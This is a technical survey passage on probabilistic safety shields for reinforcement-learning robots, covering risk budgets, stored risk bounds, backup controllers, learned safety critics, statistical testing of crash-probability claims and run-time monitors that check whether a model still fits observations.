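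In most cases, the shield built from a log nearly reached its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps. The comparison didn't include a plain running total or safety levels. A running total needs only one number besides the risk table, so it would be the natural baseline for judging whether hundreds of megabytes of histories are worth storing.

### Risk values and models behind the budget

Every shield that guarantees a limit on the probability of harm over a whole run needs the risk of each state the agent may visit. Heck and colleagues computed $V$ in advance, which took less than a second for each of their models. If the designer has only an upper bound $U$ of the kind that safety levels require, the shield can use $U$ in a running total instead. The budget is then $L - U(s_0)$, and each action uses up the average of $U$ over the next states minus $U$ at the current state. This amount can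 be negative where $U$ overstates the risk, in which case the shield adds the difference back to the budget.

Values from a short lookahead aren't enough, because the shield wouldn't count dangers beyond the horizon, such as the shortcut on Road, against the agent.

The budget also depends on the safety model. If a fast move crashes the robot with probability 0.02 instead of the modelled 0.002, five fast moves carry a crash risk of 0.096, almost ten times the limit. Heck and colleagues assume the model is fully known.

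Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues relax this assumption. They estimate a range for each unknown probability from recorded data and require the budget to be sufficient for the worst values in these ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the run-level limit holds with the same confidence. In their experiments, these shields kept the agent safe, and the reward increased with more data. Shields that used the estimated probabilities without ranges sometimes let the agent exceed the limit.

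Using the ranges reduces the number of risky actions the shield allows. With the 64,500 observations from the earlier calculation, the crash probability of "fast" could be as high as 0.012. A limit of 0.01 then allows no fast moves, and a limit of 0.05 allows four, although the true probability of 0.002 would allow 25.

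## Combining stored values with a short run-time check

A precomputed table can supply the long-range risk values needed for a running total, but it may be coarse or out of date. The designer can therefore combine it with a short lookahead. The program searches a few steps ahead in a detailed, current model, then looks up the remaining risk in the table instead of counting everything after the last step as safe.

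### Stored values at the end of the search

Let $u(s)$ be a stored upper bound on the risk from state $s$ with no step limit, with $u = 1$ for unsafe states. The recursion is the usual one, except that it starts from $u$ instead of 0. For safe states,

$$W_0(s) = u(s), \qquad W_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,W_{k-1}(s'), \qquad R_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,W_{h-1}(s').$$

Unsafe states keep the value 1 throughout. The shield applies its threshold to $R_h$ instead of $Q_h$.

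On Road, the table contains 0 for Road and 0.2 for each state of the passage. A three-step check now gives

$$R_3(\text{Road}, \text{shortcut}) = W_2(\text{P1}) = W_1(\text{P2}) = W_0(\text{P3}) = u(\text{P3}) = 0.2,$$

where the plain three-step check gave 0. The values for "slow" and "fast" are still 0 and 0.002, so a shield with ε = 0.01 blocks the shortcut and allows the other two.

With a table this accurate, a one-step search would work just as well. More steps help when the table is coarse, because the search replaces rough stored values with an exact calculation for the dangers nearest the robot.

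### The condition on the stored values

The combination is sound if, in every safe state of the model used for the search,

$$\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s') \leq u(s).$$

The stored bound $u$ must not rise on average when the agent takes the safest action. This inequality comes from optimistic value iteration and guarantees that $u$ is at least the true risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a bound with this property an inductive value function. They compute theirs on a finite abstraction of the system and require its value at the start to be within the permitted risk.

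Under this condition, $W_1$ is at most $u$. Applying the recursion to both sides shows that $W_2$ is at most $W_1$, and so on. A longer search therefore lowers the computed risk towards the true one, whereas a longer horizon in a plain lookahead check raises it. If the search is too short, the shield blocks more than necessary, but it doesn't miss a danger.

The condition also makes a run-level bound possible. Since $W_h$ is never larger than $W_{h-1}$, the term for danger beyond the horizon disappears:

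$$\Pr(\text{unsafe by step } T) \leq W_h(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(R_h(s_t,a_t)-W_h(s_t)\bigr)\right].$$

A running total can use these differences as excess risks, with a budget of $L - W_h(s_0)$.

Upper bounds that violate the condition aren't enough to keep the risk within the limit. Suppose a junction has a harmless corridor on the left and one with a risk of 0.5 on the right. The table lists 0 for the junction, 0.5 for the right corridor and, because of a rough calculation, 0.5 for the left one. Every value is at least the true risk. A robot that starts one step before the junction has a computed risk of 0 and a full budget. At the junction, a one-step search gives 0.5 for both turns, so turning right has no excess risk, and the running total allows it even if the limit is 0.01.

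The table can also be out of date. If the floor at P3 has become slippery and the crash probability there is now 0.5, a three-step search from Road stops at P3 and still returns the stored value of 0.2. A four-step search includes the crash and returns 0.5. It also shows that the entry for P3 is outdated, because searching one step from P3 raises the value from 0.2 to 0.5, which violates the condition. The program can make this comparison for every state it searches and switch to the fallback if any comparison fails, but it won't detect changes further away.

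To prepare for such changes, the designer can store worst-case values from an interval MDP. Galesloot and colleagues note that PRISM and Storm can compute these values. If the crash probability at P3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the table contains 0.5. The worst-case values satisfy the condition in every model within the ranges, so the search can use the latest estimates near the robot.

If every action carries some risk, the stored values must instead cover only the steps left after the search, with one table for each number of remaining steps.

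### Storage for a coarser table

This example has a robot with four actions and a forklift, on a floor of 100 by 100 cells. The sizes below assume 4 bytes per value.

| What the device stores | Entries | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of each action, for each pair of cells | 400 million | 1.6 GB |
| One end value for each pair of cells | 100 million | 400 MB |
| One end value for each pair of 4 × 4 blocks | 390,625 | 1.6 MB |

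The end values don't need a separate entry for each action, because the search compares the actions. This divides the number of entries by 4, and merging cells into blocks divides it by another 256. In general, merging $c$ steps in each of $d$ variables divides the number of entries by $c^d$. The detailed part of the model exists only in working memory. If each of the two vehicles moves at most one cell per step, each can reach 61 cells within five steps, which gives 3,721 combinations of positions.

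The coarse values must satisfy the condition in the detailed model. They do if the designer computes them by solving a game in which an opponent picks the real state within each block. Taking the highest exact risk in each block also gives upper bounds, but these can rise on average, like the values at the junction.

A careless choice of blocks can make the table useless. Suppose a block contains both Road and P1. Whenever the robot returns to Road, the opponent can place it in P1 and send it through the passage again, until it crashes, so the stored value for Road is 1. "Slow" keeps the robot on Road, so the computed risk of "Slow" is also 1, however long the search is. A state where the robot can wait safely should have its own entry.

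### Backup controllers

Instead of a risk table, the designer can supply a backup controller, such as one that brakes and stays put, and an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the backup controller never leaves once inside. This is equivalent to a table with $u = 0$ inside the set and $u = 1$ everywhere else, and these values satisfy the condition automatically. The search also becomes much smaller because it follows a single plan, which *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes as the agent's own policy for a short time, followed by the backup policy. The first part of the plan has to last until the next test, because the program doesn't reconsider its decision between tests.

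Model predictive shielding, the version for systems without randomness, can simulate the plan just once. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends it to systems with random disturbances. The backup controller plans a route to a resting point, follows it while correcting for disturbances, and then holds the system at that point. To test the agent's action, the program simulates many such recoveries from the predicted next state and draws a box around the simulated states at each time step. The agent may take the action if all the boxes lie within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set.

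With four state variables, Li and Bastani's formula requires simulating about 605,000 recoveries to be 99% confident that a box contains at least 99% of the possible states at one time step. If the box is the smallest one around the samples, a simpler argument shows that about 5,300 are enough. Such a box has eight sides, and it can miss more than 1% of the probability only if no sample lands in a strip of probability 0.00125 along one side.

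In the experiments, Li and Bastani used 1,500 samples and computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, instead of repeating the simulation at every step. They also estimated the invariant set by sampling. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the theorem's guarantee. Even without the shortcuts, the guarantee is only that a recoverable state is very likely to be followed by another one. It doesn't cover a run of unlimited length, because a large disturbance can occur at any step.

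The tests used a cart balancing a pole and two simulated vehicles among obstacles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds each. The shielded agent was safe in every run. If each task had 150 runs, zero failures would rule out a failure probability above about 2% with 95% confidence. In the hardest task, the shield reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%.

All these methods depend on a known region the system can return to, as *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out.

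### Adding up the tolerances

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to learn the system's behaviour from data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value and the uncertainty of that prediction, which is large where data are scarce. The program predicts one step of the agent's policy and then up to $N$ steps of the backup controller. Formulas give an ellipsoid of likely states for each step, so the program doesn't need to simulate individual recoveries. As in the 2019 method, the ellipsoids must stay within the safe states and end in the invariant set.

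Each test has a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$, the highest acceptable probability that recovery would fail. If the system starts in the invariant set, it can become unsafe only if recovery fails from some state that passed the test. The probability of this is at most the sum of the tolerances:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe by step } T) \leq \sum_{t=0}^{T} \varepsilon_t.$$

For 1,000 steps with a tolerance of 0.0001 each, the bound is 0.1, so the run is safe with probability at least 0.90.

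The tolerances can also shrink over time, so that their sum stays finite in an endless run. Goodall suggests $\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon/((t+1)^2\pi^2)$. These sum to only $\varepsilon/6$, so the designer could make each one six times as large. With a limit of 0.1, the tolerance would then be 0.061 at the first step but only 0.00000006 at the thousandth, so this would barely help an agent that needs to take risks late in the run.

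Goodall used the equal tolerances of 0.0001 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, but the shield overrode the agent at every one because the invariant set was so small that almost no state passed the test. The agent therefore used none of the permitted 0.1, and the backup controller just kept the robot standing. Goodall checked each candidate size for the invariant set with 256 simulated runs. Even if all of them succeed, the backup controller could leave the set in about 1% of runs, far more than the tolerance.

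The shielded agent did better in nine simpler tasks, including balancing a pole and avoiding obstacles. At the end of training, its measured safety probability, averaged over five runs, was 1 in all nine. It committed some safety violations early in training, before the model had enough data.

The ellipsoids are too small, which weakens the bound. Goodall takes their radius from the normal distribution of a single variable, by default 3.82 standard deviations for a probability of 0.9999. With four variables, an ellipsoid of this radius contains only about 99.4% of the distribution, and the correct radius is about 4.85. The error matters less if the safe region has few flat sides, since each side needs just a one-variable test. The tolerance must still cover all the sides and all the steps of the recovery.

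The test also takes time. Goodall measured it for the pole-balancing task with 1,000 data points and compared it with simulating 5,000 recoveries.

| Recovery steps N | Formulas | 5,000 simulated recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 s | 6.9 s |
| 20 | 1.65 s | 35.6 s |
| 100 | 6.5 s | 115.8 s |

Even 0.75 seconds is too slow for a real pole, which needs new commands many times a second. The formulas have a clear advantage at strict tolerances because their running time doesn't depend on the tolerance. Simulation would need about 46,000 recoveries per test for a tolerance of 0.0001. Goodall gives this figure for a tolerance of 0.00001, which would need about 460,000 recoveries.

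### Learned estimates of the remaining risk

If the designer has neither a risk table nor a backup controller, a neural network can learn to estimate the remaining risk. Goodall and Belardinelli did this in their 2023 shield for Atari games. The shield simulates futures of 15 steps in a learned model. Beyond that, the model's errors would build up, so two networks called safety critics estimate the penalty for later violations. This extends the check to 30 steps.

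Each violation has a penalty $C$, discounted at every step by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so a violation at step $t$ adds $\gamma^{t-1}C$ to the total penalty of a simulated future. The program counts a future as safe if this total, including the critics' estimate, is below $\gamma^{29}C$.

This works only if the critics can predict with certainty whether a violation will follow. For example, with γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.75$C$. If every simulated future ends in a state from which a crash has a probability of 0.5, the critics correctly estimate a cost of about 0.5$C$. This is below the limit, so the program counts every future as safe and reports a risk of 0. The recursion for $W_k$ avoids this mistake because it averages the end values instead of comparing each one with a limit.

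Goodall and Belardinelli also use the lower of the two critics' estimates to keep the shield from being too cautious, although an upper bound would require the higher one.

In the racing game Enduro, two other learning agents without a shield had fewer violations than this agent had with one. The main results compare complete agents, so they don't show how much the critics contributed.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applied the method to simulated robots that navigate among hazards using camera images. The agent repeatedly steered towards a hazard on the direct route and the backup policy braked, so Goodall and Belardinelli also penalized the agent for expected violations. The table shows the results with the simplest penalty, averaged over five runs. The comparison agent had no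 shield, only a penalty that adjusts during training.

| Task | Violations, shield | Violations, penalty only | Reward, shield | Reward, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Point robot, harder course | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield cut violations by 43% to 63%, but thousands remained, and the agent learned more slowly. In a run ten times as long on the easier course, the version with the simplest penalty became unstable, but two versions with more complex penalties did not.

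*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses no run-time search. The agent chooses between options, which are fixed routines such as driving to the next intersection to the north. A critic estimates the probability that an option will finish without a violation. It learns from logical rules that rate the safety of each step based on sensors for the four neighbouring cells. The shield then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1.

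This makes dangerous options less likely but doesn't block them. Suppose the agent on Road chooses the whole trip through the shortcut with probability 0.9 and "slow" with probability 0.1. The safety of the trip is 0.8, so the shield lowers the trip's probability to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.1), or about 0.88. If the agent always chooses the shortcut, the shield changes nothing. The critic also doesn't account for what happens after the option ends, so it would rate an option that stops at P3 as perfectly safe.

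Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city, with ten runs of 500,000 steps for each agent. On a large map with a military zone, an agent whose critic learned during the same training had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options. A critic trained in advance reduced violations to almost zero, but it requires collecting training data first, which may be unsafe. On a smaller map, the vehicle repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 instead of following the new command. There, the new shield had 75% fewer violations than a shield that rates only single steps, and 98% fewer with the critic trained in advance.

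### What a learned estimate does to the guarantee

The theorems in these papers leave out the learned estimate or assume that it is accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 theorem covers simulated futures without critics. With their settings, a 30-step check requires the learned model's total variation error to be at most 0.003 in every state. When the backup policy takes over, safety also depends on that policy having finished learning. Ascari and colleagues prove that repeating the exact calculation leads to the correct safety value for an option if options have a maximum length. The proof doesn't cover a neural network trained on samples, and it takes the ratings of single steps as given.

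Suppose learned end values are 1 in unsafe states and never negative, but violate the condition by up to $c$ in other states. Then $W_h$ can exceed $W_{h-1}$ by up to $c$, so each step can add up to $c$ of uncounted risk, and the bound for a run of $T$ steps grows by $Tc$. Over 1,000 steps, an error of 0.001 adds 1, which makes the bound useless. The error would have to be at most one in a million to add no more than 0.001. The guarantee for PROSH contains a similar term for the critic's largest error.

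As with a compressed table, a low average error doesn't establish such a limit. If the designer has a finite safety model, a program can check the condition in every state and raise the values that fail it until the whole table passes. The resulting bound doesn't depend on how the network learned. Without such a model, the learned estimate may still prevent many violations, but there is no proven limit on how many it will miss.

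## Stating and testing the bound for the running system

All the bounds so far apply to a model, but an operator needs a statement about the robot itself, specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The shield uses a threshold of 0.01" is too vague because it doesn't specify how long the robot runs or what it does when no action meets the threshold.

### Writing a claim that can be checked

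A complete claim has six parts. For a robot on Road with a risk budget, they could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe event | the robot crashes |
| Length of the run | 1,000 decisions, starting on Road |
| Probability | at most 0.011 per run, for any agent |
| Model assumptions | the model contains every possible transition, and conditions are the same as when the data were collected |
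| Confidence in the model | 95% |
| Fallback | "slow", if no other action fits the budget or the answer is late |

Observers must be able to recognize the unsafe event in a recording. If nobody has decided whether brushing against a pallet counts as a crash, two people can count different numbers of violations in the same test. The model assumptions should also name conditions that someone can check, such as a dry floor.

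### Adding up the ways to fail

The robot can crash in three ways. The first is bad luck within the risk limit $L$, which the designer has proved for every model in the interval MDP. The second is that the data were unrepresentative by chance, so that the ranges miss the true system. The probability of this is at most δ. The third is that an answer arrives late and the fallback takes an action that the shield would have blocked. If this happens with probability at most $p$ at each decision, it happens with probability at most $Tp$ in a run of $T$ decisions. Every crash involves at least one of the three, so

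$$\Pr(\text{crash}) \leq L + \delta + Tp.$$

With a limit of 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 decisions at one in a million each, the total is

$$0.01 + 0.05 + 1{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 0.061.$$

This is the probability of a crash when someone collects the data once and then runs one mission. It is not the crash rate over many missions, because δ concerns the data collection and every later mission uses the same ranges. If those ranges contain the true probabilities, at most 11 in 1,000 missions will crash on average. Otherwise, there is no proven limit, and all 1,000 could crash.

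It is therefore clearer to keep δ separate, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do, and to say that, with 95% confidence, the crash probability is at most 0.011 per run.

Making δ smaller requires little extra data. By Hoeffding's formula, going from δ = 0.05 to 0.001 in a model with 10,000 transitions takes about 30% more. But δ covers only sampling error, not the possibility that the data came from a different floor or an inaccurate simulator.

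### Three claims for Road

Suppose first that the model is correct and every answer arrives on time. For a shield that limits each step, the designer can delete the blocked actions from the model and compute the highest crash probability that any remaining policy can have over 1,000 decisions. The designer can then make the following claims:

- For a stored per-step shield with ε = 0.01 and no step limit, each allowed action on Road has a crash risk of at most 0.01 if the safest actions follow. Over 1,000 decisions, the robot crashes with probability at most 0.865.
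- For a three-step lookahead with ε = 0.01, each allowed action on Road has a crash risk of at most 0.01 within three steps if the safest actions follow. Over 1,000 decisions there is no useful limit, because the robot could take the shortcut 250 times.
- For a risk budget of 0.01, the robot crashes with probability at most 0.01 over 1,000 decisions, whichever agent chooses its actions.

Now suppose "fast" really crashes the robot with probability 0.004, while the model still uses 0.002. The shields allow the same actions as before, but the risks change.

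| Design | Highest crash probability, "fast" at 0.002 | Highest crash probability, "fast" at 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored per-step shield | 0.865 | 0.982 |
| Three-step lookahead | practically 1 | practically 1 |
| Risk budget of 0.01 | 0.00996 | 0.0198 |

The budget still allows five fast moves, so the risk doubles to about 0.02 and the claim is false. The claims about single decisions remain true, since 0.004 is below 0.01, but they are much weaker. If the designer's range for "fast" had extended to 0.004, the budget would have allowed only two fast moves, and the claim would have held.

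### Comparing predicted and observed risk

The tests that take the least effort should come first, because they can expose a wrong model before the robot has run many missions. The first compares the predicted risk over $h$ steps with the share of trials that end in harm. In each trial, the robot has to take the action under test and then follow the safest policy for the remaining steps, because $Q_h$ assumes it will. Otherwise, a difference may be due only to further risks the robot took.

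For "fast", the model predicts 20 crashes in 10,000 trials. If the model is right, the probability of 29 or more crashes is about 3%, so the designer can reject it if that many occur. If the true crash probability is 0.004, this test would reject the model about 97% of the time. Few operators would accept 40 real crashes, so such trials need soft obstacles or a realistic simulator.

The trials should use actions that the agent proposes. The shield blocks many actions whose risk the model overestimates, so the actions it allows are more likely to be ones whose risk the model underestimates.

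Published comparisons often find fewer collisions than predicted. *CoSel* (2026) describes a planner for self-driving cars that treats other road users as independent of each other. On maps that were new to its prediction program, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed collision frequency of 0.24. This error is on the safe side, but it can make a vehicle too hesitant. According to *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), several studies of planners with risk limits had found the same tendency, but nobody had systematically compared predicted and observed collision rates while the planner was in control.

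The average can look good even when some errors are dangerous, as in the half-wet aisle, so the designer should compare the numbers separately for different situations, such as wet and dry floors. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) groups predictions by their value and calculates a margin of error for each group. In its tests with camera-controlled systems, the margins contained the actual errors. However, the method needs a lot of labelled data, and examples of unsafe behaviour are expensive to collect on physical systems.

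The three-step lookahead would pass this first test on Road, because its prediction for the shortcut is correct for three steps.

### Counting visits to states outside the model

Next, the operator should log every state and transition that the model doesn't contain. Any of these contradicts the assumption that the model is complete, but not all of them affect the risk. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two missing transitions. One leads to another safe state and is harmless. The other leads out of a region that the model treats as permanently safe. Because the model omits this second transition, it gives a 0.9 probability of staying safe, when the true probability is 0.

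If no such event occurs in $n$ independent decisions, its probability per decision is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Three million decisions without one, or 3,000 missions, would therefore support a limit of one in a million per decision. The probability that the robot leaves the model during a mission of 1,000 decisions could still be as high as 0.001.

To learn which transitions exist, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume a known minimum probability for each one. If the minimum is 0.01, the probability of not seeing a real transition in 1,000 trials is at most 0.00004. But many of the events most important to safety may be rarer than any minimum the designer could justify.

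### Counting fallbacks and late answers

The operator should also record how often the fallback acts, why, and what happens next. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 simulated episodes in which its system failed. The fallback had activated in all 30, and in 24 the vehicle had a safety failure. The monitor could generally detect the problem, but in dense traffic the fallback controller often couldn't recover, which a test that counted only detections would have missed.

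A high fallback count is informative even if nothing goes wrong. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) includes the rates of rejected actions and fallbacks in its evaluation, because otherwise a robot that never moved would seem ideal. It also measures timeouts and the median and 99th-percentile response times. For a run of 1,000 decisions, the 99th percentile isn't strict enough, since about ten responses per run take longer.

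The figure of one in a million in the sum above is hard to establish. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is late and the fallback is unsafe in one situation in 1,000. If these events are independent, they coincide one time in a million. In practice, late answers and unsafe fallbacks are both more likely when several forklifts surround the robot. If the fallback is unsafe in one out of ten of the situations where answers are late, the true figure is one in 10,000, which adds 0.1 to the risk of the run instead of 0.001.

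A strict time limit can remove this term. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) describes a controller that calculates when its current safety guarantee will expire and starts computing the next one early enough to finish before then. If the remaining time falls to one sampling interval, a fallback takes over, which the designer has verified in advance to be safe from every state where this can happen. The proof requires a maximum computation time that the program never exceeds.

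### Running whole missions

The last test is to run complete missions under realistic conditions. If the probability of a violation is $q$ per mission, the probability of $n$ independent missions without a violation is $(1-q)^n$. To support a limit of $q$ with 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

This gives about 300 violation-free missions for a limit of 0.01 and about 3,000 for 0.001. A test can also allow some violations, but then needs more missions.

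| Violations allowed in the test | Missions for a limit of 0.01 | Missions for a limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. Extending the test after each violation, or repeating it, gives an unsafe system extra chances to pass. If developers test ten versions that each have a true risk of 0.01, the probability that at least one passes the 299-mission test is 0.40. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers a related problem, in which developers have already tuned their system to pass.

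A system that only just meets its limit will usually fail the test. A robot on Road that uses up its budget of 0.01 in every mission has a true risk of 0.00996, and its chance of completing 299 missions without a crash is about 5%. With a true risk of 0.001, the chance would be 74%. A failed test therefore does not prove the claim false, and a robot must be much safer than the limit requires to be likely to pass.

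The formula also assumes that missions are independent. If the floor is slippery on some days, all the missions on one day may share that danger. In the extreme case where each day's missions all succeed or fail together, 300 missions over 30 days count as only 30, and the lowest limit they support is 0.095. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies how such dependence affects the evidence.

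Papers often use too few runs to test a small limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured how often their agents met the safety requirement over 15 episodes at a time. Even if none of the 15 episodes has a violation, they can't support a limit below 0.18.

Rarer events take too long to test in this way. A limit of one in a million requires about three million missions, which at half an hour each would take a single robot 171 years. Testing would also have to start again after any important change to the software or the building. A simulator is faster, but its model errors can easily be larger than one in a million.

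Self-driving cars have the same problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) discusses an estimate by the research organization RAND that they would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support a claim about their fatality rate. By RAND's method, showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, over which we would expect about 43 fatal accidents.

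Evidence from before the test can reduce these distances. In one of the paper's examples, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million because the assessor already has some confidence in the car's safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing this confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. For a new kind of shield, there may be few such systems.

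### Monitoring the model during operation

Even a successful test applies only while conditions stay the same, but a monitor can keep checking whether the robot's experience still fits the model. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) does this for interval MDPs by having a program bet against the model.

The program starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it chooses a payoff for every possible next state, then multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the state that occurs. The average payoff must be at most 1 for every set of probabilities within the model's ranges. The program raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. If the model is right, its wealth doesn't grow on average, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/20, however long the run lasts. The program also raises an alarm immediately if a state occurs that the model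 treats as impossible.

In their example, a robot moves along a line of 13 cells. According to the model, it moves in the chosen direction with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise in the opposite direction. In reality, wind from the left raises this probability to 0.95 when the robot tries to go right and lowers it to 0.55 when it tries to go left. When the robot tries to go right, the program could choose a payoff of 1.1 if it goes right and 0.4 if it goes left. The highest average payoff under the model is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is permitted. If the robot always tries to go right and the program always makes this bet, the alarm goes off after about 67 steps.

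How long the monitor takes to raise an alarm depends on the data it can learn from. The averages below are for a robot that tries to go left 90% of the time.

| Monitor | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities (for reference) | 130 |
| Uses the robot's position and learns one rule for all cells | 350 |
| Uses only the probability the model gave to each outcome | 1,200 |
| Learns the probabilities separately for each cell and action | 2,100 |

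The wind is the same in every cell, so a monitor that combines evidence from all of them learns faster.

Kurečka and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on 925 combinations of system and model, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each. Where the model was correct, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. For the incorrect models, they looked at the 210,221 runs in which a reference monitor with the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their new monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two monitors based on earlier methods. The slowest case took 6.5 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough for most robots.

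On Road, even the best bet would be slow to detect that the crash probability of "fast" had doubled. This bet multiplies the stake by 2 after a crash and by slightly less than 0.998 after any other fast move. The stake would take about 3,900 fast moves to reach 20, or about 770 missions with five fast moves each, and the robot would crash about 15 times in that period.

The monitor should therefore track more frequent events with the same cause. Suppose the model also includes harmless skids, which occur in 5% of fast moves, and a slippery floor doubles the rates of both skids and crashes. The best bet on skids then needs only about 145 fast moves, or 29 missions, during which an average of 0.6 crashes occur. For this to work, the designer has to include skids in the safety model even though they are harmless.

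A monitor can also check the stored risk values by testing whether they rise on average by more than the excess risk charged to the budget. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) use the betting method to test conditions of this kind. In one experiment, they weakened a controller's commands so that the condition failed at every step. Each of their three monitors raised an alarm in all 50 runs when the commands were 20% weaker, but in at most 19 runs when they were 5% weaker. The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

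Some monitors limit false alarms separately for each episode, as in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026). A limit of 5% per episode could produce up to about 50 false alarms in 1,000 episodes. Restarting the monitor for each mission would also discard the evidence from earlier missions, and a single mission on Road provides only five fast moves. A monitor that carries its wealth over between missions avoids both problems.

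The operator also has to decide in advance what happens after an alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a response, a deadline and a responsible person or authority for each assumption that a monitor checks. On Road, the response could be to block "fast" at the next decision and keep it blocked until someone has collected new data and recomputed the budget.
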